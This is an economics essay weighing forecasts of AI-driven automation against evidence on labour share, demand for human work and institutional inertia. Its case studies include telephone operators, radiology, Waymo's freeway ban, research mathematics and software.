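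Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, doubts that this feedback loop will run so far. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel reported on 27 November that Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil gives roughly a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. He questions whether better software can keep producing large gains while computing power and real-world data stay roughly fixed. He predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to control robots to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. His forecast has moved a long way since an earlier conversation with Patel, when he estimated that AGI would take another three decades.

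Patel's date is for what AI can do, while Erdil's is for full automation, so AI could match every expert in 2030 and people could still be working in 2040. Unlike Amodei, neither man forecast how many jobs would be lost by a certain year. But they disagree about the feedback loop, and the next two or three years should provide strong evidence for one side or the other.

The last stretch of automation could also be slow. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models AI that learns from the data that production generates. If the economy in the model moves towards full automation, the share of tasks that people do shrinks more and more slowly. For example, if that share were 20% after ten years and halved each time the number of years doubled, it would be 10% after twenty years and 5% after forty. The model still produces explosive growth and stagnant long-run wages, so having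 tasks left to do doesn't guarantee people a share of the gains.

How suddenly pay falls depends on what is scarce. In Restrepo's model, if the software exists but computing power is scarce, machines take over work gradually and total wages rise as they do. If computing power is plentiful but the software is missing, a breakthrough can automate a kind of work all at once, and pay drops suddenly for workers who have no other work to move to. Patel's feedback loop could therefore lead to the more gradual transition, since software would improve faster than data centres and robots could be built. The transition would be less gradual if the new software also needed far less computing power to do the same work.

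Office workers would probably feel the effects first. In the most extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which Anthropic published, GDP is 32% higher by 2030 and pay for cognitive work is 11.5% lower than without AI, while pay in other occupations grows faster than it otherwise would. An electrician could do very well for years, until robots became cheap enough to compete with her.

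## Does the demand for human-made things last?

Philip Trammell expects the taste for human work to slow the fall in the labour share without reversing it. In his formula, workers end up with nearly all the income, but he spends most of his essay, which Forethought published in March 2026, arguing that this won't happen.

He takes no position on whether wages will rise or fall. He thinks it would matter little if the labour share settled at, say, 3% instead of zero, or if it stayed high only because a few star entertainers earned enormous sums, because in both cases wealth and influence would mostly pass to people who own or inherit capital.

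### A ceiling that keeps rising

In the original formula, machine-made goods can add at most 10 units of wellbeing. Trammell thinks inventors will keep raising that limit, and his example is Mongolia in the year 1000. An economist there could have reasoned that horses, cheese and yurts would become plentiful while a song would always take a singer just as long, so Mongolians would eventually spend nearly everything on singers. A thousand years later, people spend almost nothing on singers, mostly because inventors created things that no number of horses could replace, such as cars and smartphones.

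Trammell rewrites the formula to allow for this:

u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

N is the ceiling, which rises as new goods arrive. K and L are still the quantities of machine-made goods and human labour per person. One more unit of machine-made goods is now worth e^(−K/N), and one more unit of labour e^(−L). If L stays at 1 and N grows in step with K, so that K/N is always 1, one more unit of either is worth e^(−1). Spending then depends only on the quantities, and the labour share is 1/(1 + K).

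| Machine-made goods (K) | Labour share if N stays at 10 | Labour share if N grows in step with K |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 20 | 12% | 5% |
| 50 | 52% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |

In the right-hand column, workers' pay buys as many machine-made goods at K = 100 as at K = 10, and they have more kinds to choose from. But the economy produces ten times as many of these goods, and the income from the increase goes to the machines' owners.

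The result depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If N grew only with the square root of K, it would be 10 when K reached 100, and consumers would again spend 99% of their budgets on human labour. But Trammell doubts that slow invention would protect workers. If new goods were valuable but hard to invent, he would expect a rising share of income to go to research, which machines would do. US spending on research and development has already grown from under 1% of GDP before 1950 to 3.5%.

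Computing gives some idea of whether new uses keep up with supply. In his *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Patel pointed out that the number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold, yet the economist Chad Jones found that the share of the economy spent on computing has been falling. Trammell's "pessimistic framing" of Moore's law is that the value of computation halves every 18 months. This matches the original formula, in which the value of one more unit falls faster than the quantity rises. But recently the value of computation has risen. An H100, a chip used to run AI models, costs more to rent than it did three years ago, because better models can do more valuable work on it. Three years of prices for one chip don't prove much, but they fit Trammell's prediction that intelligent machines will keep finding new uses for themselves.

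A weakness of the Mongolian example is that singing can be recorded. People today hear far more singing than anyone did in the year 1000, but they hear it on recordings, so one singer can serve millions of listeners. The tiny share of income that goes to singers therefore reflects recording technology as well as competition from cars and phones. Nursing can't be recorded and replayed, so its share of income wouldn't shrink for that reason.

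Trammell also compares human workers to Coca-Cola. The average American drinks several times as much soda as a century ago, and the company can choose how much Coke to sell. If other sodas had all been identical, drinkers would have tired of them and Coke's share of the market would have grown. Instead, rivals developed new drinks, and original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today. Being "the real thing" had some value, but not enough for Coke to keep its share against hundreds of alternatives.

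This example implies a better outcome for workers than Trammell suggests. If the labour share fell in the same proportion from today's level of about 60% of income, it would still be about 24% in the 2110s. That would be a huge loss, but Imas could fairly call the remaining share substantial. For the labour share to approach zero, new goods would have to keep gaining market share for much longer than soda makers have, or gain it much faster.

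### Beaches and lawsuits

In the original formula, human labour becomes valuable because it is the only thing that stays scarce. Trammell lists many other scarce things that need few or no workers, including minerals, natural beaches, historical artifacts, uncrowded flight paths and anything under patent. As machine-made goods get cheaper, people could spend the money they save on these instead of on human labour. Mining alone makes up 1.2% of American GDP. The arts, entertainment and recreation together make up 1.1%, and wages in that sector come to less than 0.6% of GDP.

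Some goods also stay valuable because people use them to beat each other. Suppose two companies are suing each other and each spends $1 million on legal work. If AI makes legal work ten times cheaper and both companies buy ten times as much, they still spend $1 million each, and neither is closer to winning. The money now goes to the owners of the machines that do the work.

Trammell thinks such contests could turn out in different ways. Beyond some point, more legal argument may stop changing verdicts, and spending on it would then fall. In a war, the side with slightly more weapons might almost always win, so each country would want more however many it had, and military spending could take an ever larger share of income. He also lists marketing, hacking and religious evangelism as contests of this kind.

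This is a good reason to doubt that the labour share could rise to 99%. It is a weaker reason to expect a labour share of zero, since a contest that takes a constant share of income leaves the rest for other things.

### The time it takes to enjoy a person's work

A human service can lose customers even if it is free, because it takes time. An hour at a concert can't be spent on anything else, and Trammell expects machines to make the alternatives much better. People already spend far more in total on films than on theatre, even though a theatre ticket usually costs more than a cinema ticket.

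He adjusts the formula again to show this:

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^(−K)) + L

L is now the fraction of their time that people spend enjoying human work, and N measures how good machine-made goods are. People get 1 unit of wellbeing if they spend all their time on human work, and N(1 − e^(−K)) if they spend it all on machine-made goods. If N is 0.8, human work always gives more wellbeing. If N is 2, machine-made goods give more once K passes about 0.69, and people stop spending any time on human work.

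That sudden switch comes from assuming that the fiftieth hour with a person is worth as much as the first. If people instead get bored of both human company and machine entertainment, they will divide their time between them, and will still spend a little of it with other people even when machines are more entertaining. One reader commented under the essay that some services make no sense without a person, and that a robot tantra workshop isn't a tantra workshop. Trammell can accept that, because his argument only requires machines to offer something people would rather do, even if it isn't a perfect copy of the workshop.

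The argument also applies to some services more than others. Concerts and guided hikes take up the customer's time, but a childminder frees up parents' time, and a judge's work on a case takes up almost none of the public's. Trammell extends the argument to appetite and space in the house, since every human-cooked meal replaces one that a machine might cook better, but it still doesn't cover much of care work and public decision-making.

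The customer might also want only a small human contribution. A tailor could add one stitch to a machine-made suit without making it less comfortable. Trammell doubts that people would place much value on such a stitch, and even if they did, adding it probably wouldn't employ many tailors.

### Rich people who would rather invest

Imas argues that the desire to be ahead of others will keep rich people spending on human work. Trammell answers that they can also compete by owning more. People accept lower returns to own sports teams, racehorses and newspapers, and he suspects that status was part of why Elon Musk bought Twitter. Some compete over who has the most wealth. Participants in Imas's experiments could bid for T-shirts and art prints but could not show off by investing.

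Over time, the people who prefer investing will own more of the economy. Suppose two people each start with $1 million. One spends enough on concerts, tutors and dinners that her wealth grows by only 2% a year, while the other lives modestly and his grows by 5%. After a century, she has about $7 million and he has about $131 million, or 95% of their combined wealth. The economy will then produce mostly what he wants, which might be space probes or a longer life. Trammell adds that some philanthropists would never run out of uses for capital, for example if they wanted to create as many happy artificial minds as possible.

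Patel gave the present-day example of Mark Zuckerberg, who hires martial arts instructors and dancers but holds most of his wealth in Meta stock and would rather the company built data centres than paid him dividends to spend. Imas replied that returns on investment will fall if people have all the machine-made goods they want, which would push the rich towards consumption. He noted that investment has grown enormously since 1820 and labour's share of income has stayed high.

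But until now, investing has also paid workers, who built the railways and factories. If robots build the next data centre, the money invested in it will pay almost no workers. So Imas's historical evidence is weak on this point. He may be right about returns, but they would have to fall a long way to change the minds of people who value owning more for its own sake.

### Richer buyers and a falling labour share

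The American economy has already had something like a contest between the taste for human work and the spread of machines. In *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, Joachim Hubmer (2023) calculated how much of the price of each good ends up as workers' pay, including pay at the suppliers, and matched these figures to surveys of household spending. Richer households spent a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services, and according to the earlier working paper (Hubmer, 2018), this was true throughout 1980 to 2015. Economic growth should therefore have raised the labour share.

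Instead, the labour share was roughly stable from the 1950s until about 1980 and then fell. Hubmer attributes the fall to cheaper machines. Relative to consumer goods, equipment and software became about 3% cheaper a year before 1982 and about 6% cheaper a year afterwards, and companies used more of them in place of workers. Richer buyers' spending on labour-intensive goods offset this until the early 1980s, but could not fully offset it after that. In the 2018 version, the model produces a fall of 5.3% in the labour share, or 3.7% when fitted to the investment data.

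Both sides cite this study, Imas for the spending patterns and Trammell for the falling labour share. Trammell says the share fell because people kept inventing new things for machines to do, but he concedes that Hubmer doesn't present his findings that way. The study measures the effect of cheaper equipment, so it is only indirect evidence about new goods. It doesn't directly support Imas either, because "labour-intensive" includes workers whom the buyer never sees. A household that spends more on restaurant meals also pays the people who pack the vegetables, and it probably wouldn't mind if robots did the packing.

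Imas also doubts that there was a decline. He told Patel that statisticians have changed their accounting over the past few decades, and that one paper finds no decline if the accounting stays the same. Hubmer wrote in 2018 that economists agreed there had been a decline but still debated its size.

### Imas's reply and Trammell's answer

Imas replied to Trammell at the end of *What will be scarce?*, and the two continued the discussion in the comments. Imas wrote that Trammell was asking about labour's share of total income in the very long run, while he himself was asking which sectors would gain spending and jobs once commodities became cheap.

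The relational sector's share of spending can rise while labour's share of income falls. Suppose the relational sector takes 20% of spending and pays out 80% of its income as wages, while the rest of the economy pays out 55%. The labour share is then 60%. Now suppose the relational sector doubles to 40% of spending, but machines do more of its work, so wages are only 50% of its income. If wages in the rest of the economy fall to 10% of income, the labour share drops to 26%, less than half of what it was.

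Trammell replied that, if this was the difference between them, his question was what mattered for the labour share. Imas's formal model includes no new goods, although AI will surely speed up their invention. Imas then accepted that his essay had overstated the difference. They disagree about whether new machine-made goods will outweigh the shift in spending towards services with a human element, and Imas thinks they won't.

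History seems to favour Trammell, since industrialisation put many artisans out of business. Imas thinks they lost because of price, not because customers stopped caring who made things. A machine-made shirt or chair met the basic need at a tiny fraction of the price, and most households were too poor to pay for more. He expects people to go back to paying for human-made things once the basics cost almost nothing, and he thinks the rich already do this when they buy handmade clothes and hand-prepared food.

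Trammell thinks today's rich are a poor guide to future spending. The rich have spent more than the poor on human services since the Dark Ages, and people are now hundreds of times richer, yet the share they spend on human performers is "~0". Studying a medieval Englishman with forty times the average income would have been little help in predicting how an American on $40,000 would live in 2026, because the medieval rich had no cars or phones to buy. Today's billionaires likewise can't yet buy whatever AI will invent.

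Imas objected that medieval buyers never had to choose between an artisan and a machine, whereas billionaires do and still buy human work. He also thinks performers are the wrong group to look at. Trammell granted that if medicine and coffee count as partly relational, the relational share of spending may have risen a lot over time and could keep rising.

The spending of medieval lords and modern billionaires doesn't settle whether demand for human-made things will last. A medieval lord needed servants to carry water and cook dinner because nothing else could, so his spending is little evidence of whether he wanted human company. Billionaires have more alternatives, but no machine can yet do everything a good tutor or nurse does, so they still hire people partly to get the job done. Imas's evidence is better where a good machine-made version already exists, as with clothes, but making clothes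 by hand for the rich employs very few people.

### When people can choose a machine

Music is one of the largest tests so far. According to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), the French streaming service was receiving about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day by June, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Yet these tracks made up only 1% to 3% of streams, and up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent, mostly bots playing songs to collect royalties. If the true figures were 2% and 85%, people listening to AI music would account for about 0.3% of all streams.

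*Dream machine* (2026) compares this to the lasting audience for human chess and argues that listeners will always need a human source. The numbers don't support such a strong conclusion. Deezer removes AI tracks from its recommendations and editorial playlists, and says this is why their share of streams is low. New uploads also compete with decades of famous songs, so most new human music gets few listeners too. The share is also growing. It was about 0.5% in November 2025, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*.

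Listeners seem much less bothered by AI music when nobody tells them what it is. The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026) reports that AI-generated bands draw millions of streams on Spotify without disclosing that they are AI. In a Deezer-commissioned survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 97% couldn't pick out the human song from two AI ones. *Echoes of Humanity* (2025) found that listeners did no better than chance with random pairs of songs, although they could tell the difference when the two songs were very similar.

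So the demand for human music depends partly on labels, and someone has to enforce them. Even then, labels may have little effect. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025), people rated music they believed came from a soundtrack 3.15 on average, compared with 2.87 for music labeled as AI. But they rated unlabeled music 2.89, almost the same as music with the AI label.

People's willingness to pay doesn't always favour humans either. *Creative destruction* (2026) set up an experimental market for games, some designed by people and some by AI. Consumers would pay more for the AI's games whether or not they knew who had designed them. The AI's advantage was over a third smaller when they knew, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The result shows that people will pay extra for something they know a machine made if they like it better. It doesn't show that AI would beat a professional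 studio, because the human designers in this part of the study were amateurs.

Trammell expects taxis to go the same way. He says many people already prefer a Waymo robotaxi to an Uber with a human driver, and he predicts that nearly everyone eventually will, especially once a robot can help with the bags. He gives no data for this. Waymo was providing more than half a million rides a week in November 2026, according to Fortune, so many passengers are willing to ride without a driver, though price and waiting times also affect their choice. Most passengers only want to get somewhere, so driving is one of the easiest cases for his argument.

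Human players have kept their audience much better. Trammell agrees that people spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch bots, and finds it hard to imagine that football would be different. But a few players can entertain the whole world, so this demand protects very few jobs.

Jobs built on conversation matter more for employment and may be harder to automate. *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (2026) reports four experiments in which an AI representative either opened with small talk about the flu season or skipped it. The small talk backfired, and the researchers tested the explanation that customers didn't expect it and found it awkward. This is encouraging for human sales staff, but part of the effect may wear off, since people who grow up with talking machines will expect them to chat.

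Imas finds this question hard. Many people have told him that patients will eventually see an AI therapist as the better product. He suggested that the preference for people might last because those who have it are more likely to find a partner and have children. Patel replied that this depends on how people reproduce in the future. In any case, evolution is far too slow to protect therapists working today.

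### Jobs that people want to keep human

A moral objection could last longer than awkwardness. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes a 2025 study in which Simon Friis and James Riley tried to separate doubts about how well AI works from the belief that using it is wrong in itself. They surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. Each person rated a sample of the occupations twice, first with today's AI in mind and then imagining an AI that did the job better than a person at lower cost.

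The public supported automating 30% of occupations with today's AI, and 58% if AI were better and cheaper. People remained ambivalent about or opposed to automating the other 42%, which included bakers and nuclear reactor operators. For 12% of occupations, they found automation morally repugnant however well the machine performed.

*Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) reports scores, on a scale from 1 to 7, of 5.91 for clergy, 5.86 for childcare workers, 5.64 for marriage and family therapists, and 5.52 for athletes. File clerks scored 2.17. The protected jobs match Imas's relational sector reasonably well and include some large occupations, such as childcare. But 12% of occupations could employ much more or less than 12% of workers, because the survey counted rare and common job titles equally.

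The shift from 30% to 58% makes it less likely that public opinion will protect most jobs. A sentence or two about a better machine was enough to change people's answers, which suggests that much of today's resistance is about quality. The 12% is more encouraging for workers, but it comes from people who gave up nothing by objecting. A parent who finds robot childcare repugnant in a survey might feel differently if it cost $200 a month and human childcare cost $2,000. Objections could also grow. Riley says in *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) that people may be less comfortable once automation starts happening. The survey also didn't ask them about their own jobs.

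### What would settle it

Imas asks whether human workers are like horses, which people replaced without regret because they only wanted the transport. His argument requires that workers be different, so that customers value a doctor's or teacher's service less when an equally good machine provides it.

The surveys Imas has called for would use conjoint analysis, in which people choose between versions of a product that differ in several ways at once. Patients might choose between clinic visits that differ in price, waiting time, accuracy, and whether a machine does everything or a human doctor explains the diagnosis. If they are equally happy with a $50 machine visit and an otherwise identical $70 visit with the doctor, then the doctor's involvement is worth $20 to them. Researchers would have to repeat this for every major task in the economy, which is why he talks about a "Manhattan Project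 for data".

How that premium changes with income matters more than its size. Suppose a household's income doubles and it makes the same number of visits to the doctor. If the amount it will pay for the doctor's part rises from $20 to $50, human doctors get a larger share of its budget, as Imas predicts. If the amount rises only to $30, their share shrinks, even though the household values them more than before.

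*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed about 2,400 people on what they would pay to hand tasks to an AI agent. The median price was highest for help with work, at $8.99 a month. People who trusted AI more were more likely to pay something, but among those who would pay, people with more trust didn't offer significantly more. Rising trust might therefore bring in many new customers for AI without leading each of them to spend a lot. It remains unclear how many of these customers would pay to keep a person involved.

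Surveys like these can't answer Trammell's main objection. Patel pointed out, and Imas agreed, that nobody can say how much they would spend on a good that doesn't exist yet. The only way to find out is to track what people buy as new goods arrive. The most useful cases will be those where the machine is already as good as the person and customers know which one they are getting.

Deezer plans to let users exclude AI music from their searches by the end of 2026, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). In a 2025 survey, 45% of streaming users said they would like to filter out AI music, so the number who use the filter will show how far people act on what they say. Because using the filter is free, a better test would be to charge $2 a month for it and see how many people still pay after five years.

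## Does competition overcome slow institutions?

Where customers don't mind dealing with a machine, slow institutions may be the main reason people keep their jobs. The usual objection is that faster companies can take a slow company's customers, so work can change even if the slow company doesn't. Altman used Blockbuster as an example of inertia, but the company went bankrupt in 2010, about twelve years after Netflix began renting DVDs by post.

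New companies can adopt AI more easily than old ones. An established insurer has managers, contracts and software suited to a large staff, while a start-up can plan around AI from its first day.

### An AI that a company could hire

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to the electric motor, which raised productivity only after owners rebuilt their factories. But AI might require much less change if it could join a workplace the way a new employee does. A new bookkeeper gets a login, a week of explanations and someone to ask, and she learns the rest from old emails and her own mistakes. The company doesn't redesign the office for her, and it wouldn't need to for an AI that could take the same briefing and use the same software. Once the company had taught one AI its customs, it could run a hundred copies of it the next day.

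Replacing the old with the new, and changing nothing else, would also save more this time. Power was a small part of a factory's costs, so a new engine on its own made little difference. But an accounting firm spends most of its money on wages, so an AI that only took over the staff's existing work would save a lot.

Today's agents can't do this reliably. They still fail most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, even though those projects come with a written brief. A hundred copies of one agent would also share the same blind spots, unlike a hundred bookkeepers.

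The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that institutions will absorb AI slowly but thinks this is a fact about institutions that shows very little about AI. She thinks smartphones, search engines and social media, which took off in years, are better comparisons than the personal computer. They are weak comparisons for work, though, because people could adopt them without their employers changing anything. She also concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

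### How large the cost gap must be

Suppose an accounting firm charges $100 to prepare a tax return. It spends $60 on wages and $30 on everything else, and keeps $10 as profit. A new firm that relies on AI has the same other costs and wants the same profit. Customers trust the firm they know, so assume they will switch only for a price 20% lower.

The new firm must then charge $80. After profit and other costs, it has $40 left for wages and AI, so it must do the work for a third less than the old firm pays. But the old firm could respond by giving up its profit and charging $90. If another $10 of its costs is for equipment it has already bought, it could match the new firm's $80 for a few years.

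| Old firm's price | New firm's price | Left for wages and AI | Saving needed on the $60 wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $80 | $40 | 33% |
| $90 | $72 | $32 | 47% |
| $80 | $64 | $24 | 60% |

A competitor that uses AI to do the work for a quarter of the cost will put the old firm out of business here unless the old firm adopts the AI too, but a 10% saving won't be enough.

The gap matters less where wages are a small part of costs. If wages were only $20 of the $90 cost, a rival with no staff could charge $80. The old firm could stop it by cutting its own price to $90, because the rival would then have to charge $72 and would make only $2 on each return.

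Even a firm with uncompetitive costs loses customers only as fast as they consider switching. If 15% of an accounting firm's customers look for a new accountant each year and all of those leave, the firm still has 44% of its customers after five years and 20% after ten.

Patel asked Trammell and Imas whether AI could take many jobs while saving too little money to compensate the people who lost them. Trammell thought this could happen only if AI cost just slightly less than the workers it replaced. Competition between firms would also be weak in that case, because a rival that saves 2% can't offer a discount big enough to make customers switch. A manager might still lay people off to save 2%.

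### Ninety years to replace the telephone operator

Early telephone users told an operator whom they wanted to call, and she connected them by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In 1889, Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a machine that could do this. The Bell System, AT&T's network of regional companies, installed its first dial telephones thirty years later, in Norfolk, Virginia. Machines connected calls for 32% of its telephones by 1930 and 60% by 1940. Bell closed its last manual exchange, on California's Santa Catalina Island, in June 1978.

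Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, asked why this took so long. At first the machines weren't good enough. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor improved the service. The machines didn't match operators on speed and accuracy until the late 1910s.

By then, almost everything else in the business depended on operators. They timed calls, wrote the billing tickets and helped confused callers. Callers asked for an exchange by name, followed by four digits, but a dial could send only numbers, so AT&T assigned letters to the numbers on the dial. It also had to replace handsets and directories, rewire exchanges, teach the public to dial and get regulators to approve new prices.

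Feigenbaum and Gross's model shows why a company in this position might automate nothing for years and then automate everything. Suppose billing, which depended on switching, costs $100 per customer before any savings. Automating the switching saves $10, and automating the billing saves another $10. Doing both the same way, whether by hand or by machine, also saves $15, because the two are then compatible.

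Doing both by hand costs $85. Automating only the switching raises the cost to $90, while automating both lowers it to $65, excluding the price of the machines. A new company has no manual system to clash with and can start at $65, which is a good reason to expect start-ups to automate first.

The decades after 1919 have a different explanation. Manual switching became much harder as cities grew, because an exchange with n subscribers has n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, which is about 500,000 for 1,000 subscribers and over a billion for 45,000. Machines therefore saved far more in cities than in small towns. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least partly switched to dial, compared with 7% of those outside the largest 500.

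AI should avoid some of these delays. A small business can rent it by the hour, so the business doesn't need a big city's customer base to justify the cost. AT&T had to change its telephones and directories because its machine could process only numbers. A machine that could recognise a name spoken by a caller, connect the call and write the billing ticket could have replaced the operator without those changes. That supports the idea of hiring AI like a worker, although sceptical local managers and public anger about lost jobs would still have slowed adoption.

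AT&T also had little competition, since a 1913 settlement with the government made it in effect a regulated monopoly. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that rivals would have made it automate faster, because regulation already rewarded it for spending on equipment, and rivals would have split the market into smaller networks that gained less from machines. They add that automating the exchanges took from 1912 to 1976 in Britain and from 1912 to 1991 in Australia. But state postal organisations ran the telephones in both countries without competition, so none of the three cases shows how fast a competitive industry would have automated.

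The change was slow across the country but sudden for the operators in each city. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compared cities that switched at different times. The switch took a few minutes, and the number of young women working as operators in a city then fell by 50% to 80%. Some operators kept their jobs because they still had to handle long-distance calls, directory enquiries and emergencies.

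The researchers used family trees from a genealogy website to follow individual operators from one census to the next, even when they married and changed their names. Operators whose city had switched were less likely to be working at all ten years later, and those who did work were more likely to have a lower-paying occupation. The effects were largest for operators over 25.

Women who came of age after the switch did much better. They were as likely to have a job as earlier cohorts had been, often as secretaries, typists or restaurant staff. Much of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that hadn't employed secretaries before. Imas told Patel that the operators mostly ended up underemployed and on lower pay, which is roughly right for those who lost their jobs but not for the women who came after them.

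But a telephone switch, like the electronic calculator, couldn't do the jobs that people moved into next, so we can infer much less about AGI from this recovery.

### Radiologists after Hinton's forecast

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, because AI would obviously outperform them. By June 2025 the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital group, had 55% more radiologists than in 2016, according to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025). Mayo was already using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology. Hinton has since withdrawn the forecast.

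Radiologists also remain among the best-paid doctors in the United States, which would be surprising if hospitals needed fewer of them. But Mayo is only one famous hospital, and it may have drawn some of its patients and staff from elsewhere.

Demand probably rose partly because older populations need more scans and doctors order more of them when results come back quickly. But if AI had made each of Mayo's radiologists 30% faster, the clinic would need about twice as much work to keep 55% more of them busy. More likely, AI has saved them less time than that.

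Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors on which scan to order, discuss difficult cases and carry out procedures such as biopsies. Mayo uses over 250 models, which suggests that most of them do something narrow, such as measuring one organ, and a doctor still has to combine the findings and take responsibility for the report.

Hinton was therefore wrong about more than institutions. He also seems to have treated a job as a single task, and he expected the technology to be ready sooner than it was. Doctors who ignored his advice in 2016 have done well so far. But someone who starts training in 2026 might work until the 2060s, and Mayo's hiring over nine years is weak evidence of how that career will go.

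### Robotaxis and the freeway ban

A robotaxi does all of the driving, but it needs a permit. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, provides half a million rides a week. That many rides would require roughly 6,000 full-time drivers, if each gave two rides an hour for forty hours a week.

Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, an 82% reduction (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). That implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,025.

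The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which has no stake in Waymo's success, found a smaller but still large difference. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

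California still barred driverless Waymos from its freeways. On 5 November 2026, three of the cars drove into a construction zone, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Five days later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles imposed the ban, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) also reports similar incidents in May. Waymo said nobody was hurt in the recent ones.

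The order covered only California, but Waymo stopped its commercial freeway rides everywhere. According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted Waymo's freeway rides in the state.

The regulator could be right and the safety statistics could also be accurate. A self-driving car can be much safer than a human driver on average and still be dangerous to people repairing a road. Because the whole fleet runs similar software, one weakness can affect every car. Regulators don't take all human drivers off the road when one of them crashes into roadworks, but a company that can copy a trained AI overnight risks having a regulator stop every copy at once.

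A company can't offer a service without the required permit, however low its fares, so competition has limits here. But the ban lasts only until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, and its cars still run on city streets. The ban also doesn't reserve any work for human drivers. Competition may even help end it, because a company that handled roadworks well could be the only one offering driverless freeway rides in California.

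### Mathematics, where nobody needs permission

If institutions are the main thing slowing AI down, research mathematics should change quickly. Nobody needs a licence to publish a proof, and a wrong one rarely hurts anybody. Computers can check many proofs, so readers don't have to trust whoever produced them.

In February, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) quoted the mathematician Martin Hairer, who thought his field was "quite 'safe'" because he hadn't seen a language model produce a genuinely new idea. The blogger didn't disagree but warned that this could change quickly. In May, an AI disproved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, and in October, OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to open problems.

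Three MIT mathematicians, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), asked graduate students and postdocs how they felt about AI in mathematics. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* reports 268 responses from nearly 60 institutions, collected between 17 September and 8 October. About 70% of respondents said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Nearly all respondents answered before OpenAI's October release.

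The survey spread through mailing lists and word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to fill it in. The researchers call it an informal temperature check. It also measures what mathematicians expect, not whether they have lost jobs.

One respondent imagined a university choosing between $2,000 of AI use and a postdoc at $40,000 a year. The AI would save 95%, far more than the new accounting firm needed. But a university doesn't lose its income when someone else produces proofs more cheaply, because its money comes from students, governments and donors. It also needs people to teach, and grants and permanent posts run for years, so employment could change slowly even though the research has changed within months.

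Competition between applicants may have an effect sooner. Another respondent feared that employers would start to expect dozens of papers from people who don't fully understand them. Of those who reported how they paid for AI subscriptions, 62% paid at least partly with their own money, which gives richer students an advantage.

Some would rather leave than compete this way. One said they enjoyed mathematics less when AI did as much of it as possible, even if they could keep up with their peers. This complicates the argument that people will keep working because they like to. People usually like particular kinds of work, and AI may take over those parts of their jobs. A mathematician who loved solving problems might not want a career explaining a machine's solutions.

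### Software since 2023

Almost anyone can start a software company, and few customers ask who wrote the code, so software was one of the most likely places for the disruption Altman expected after GPT-4. More than three years later, programmers' daily work has changed enormously, but that disruption hasn't happened.

According to oliviahelens, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code wrote about 90% of its own code, and some companies now write very little code by hand. But the GitHub study described earlier found that releases have grown far less than the amount of code.

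The accounting example suggests why competition hasn't done more. If coding is about a third of the work, as Narayanan estimates, free coding would cut a software company's wage bill by about 33%. With that saving, a new company could just undercut an established one that kept its old prices, but not one that lowered them. The established company can also buy the same coding agents just as soon. Its customers have years of data in its product, so they may want much more than a 20% discount before they switch.

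This protection weakens as AI does more of the work. An agent that could also find out what users want, test the product and deal with complaints might save 80% of the wage bill, and established companies would then have to adopt it or lose customers. So three quiet years are weak evidence of what would happen after AGI.

Layoffs could also come before demand for software grows. Patel suggested that a company can save money immediately by firing engineers, even if people later find uses for much more software. A boom five years later would do little to help the engineers who had lost their jobs.

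### What separates fast cases from slow ones

| | Who answers for mistakes | Who may enter | Demand for the service | What machines have taken over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone switching | The telephone company | Few rivals after 1913 | Grew fast | Local calls first, later nearly all |
| Radiology | Doctors and hospitals | Licensed doctors | Probably grew | Narrow parts of the job |
| Taxis | The robotaxi company | Companies with a permit | May grow if fares fall | All of the driving |
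| Mathematics | The author, with little at stake | Anyone | Depends on funding | Much of the proving, little of the teaching |
| Software | The software company | Almost anyone | Grew enormously | Most of the coding at some companies |

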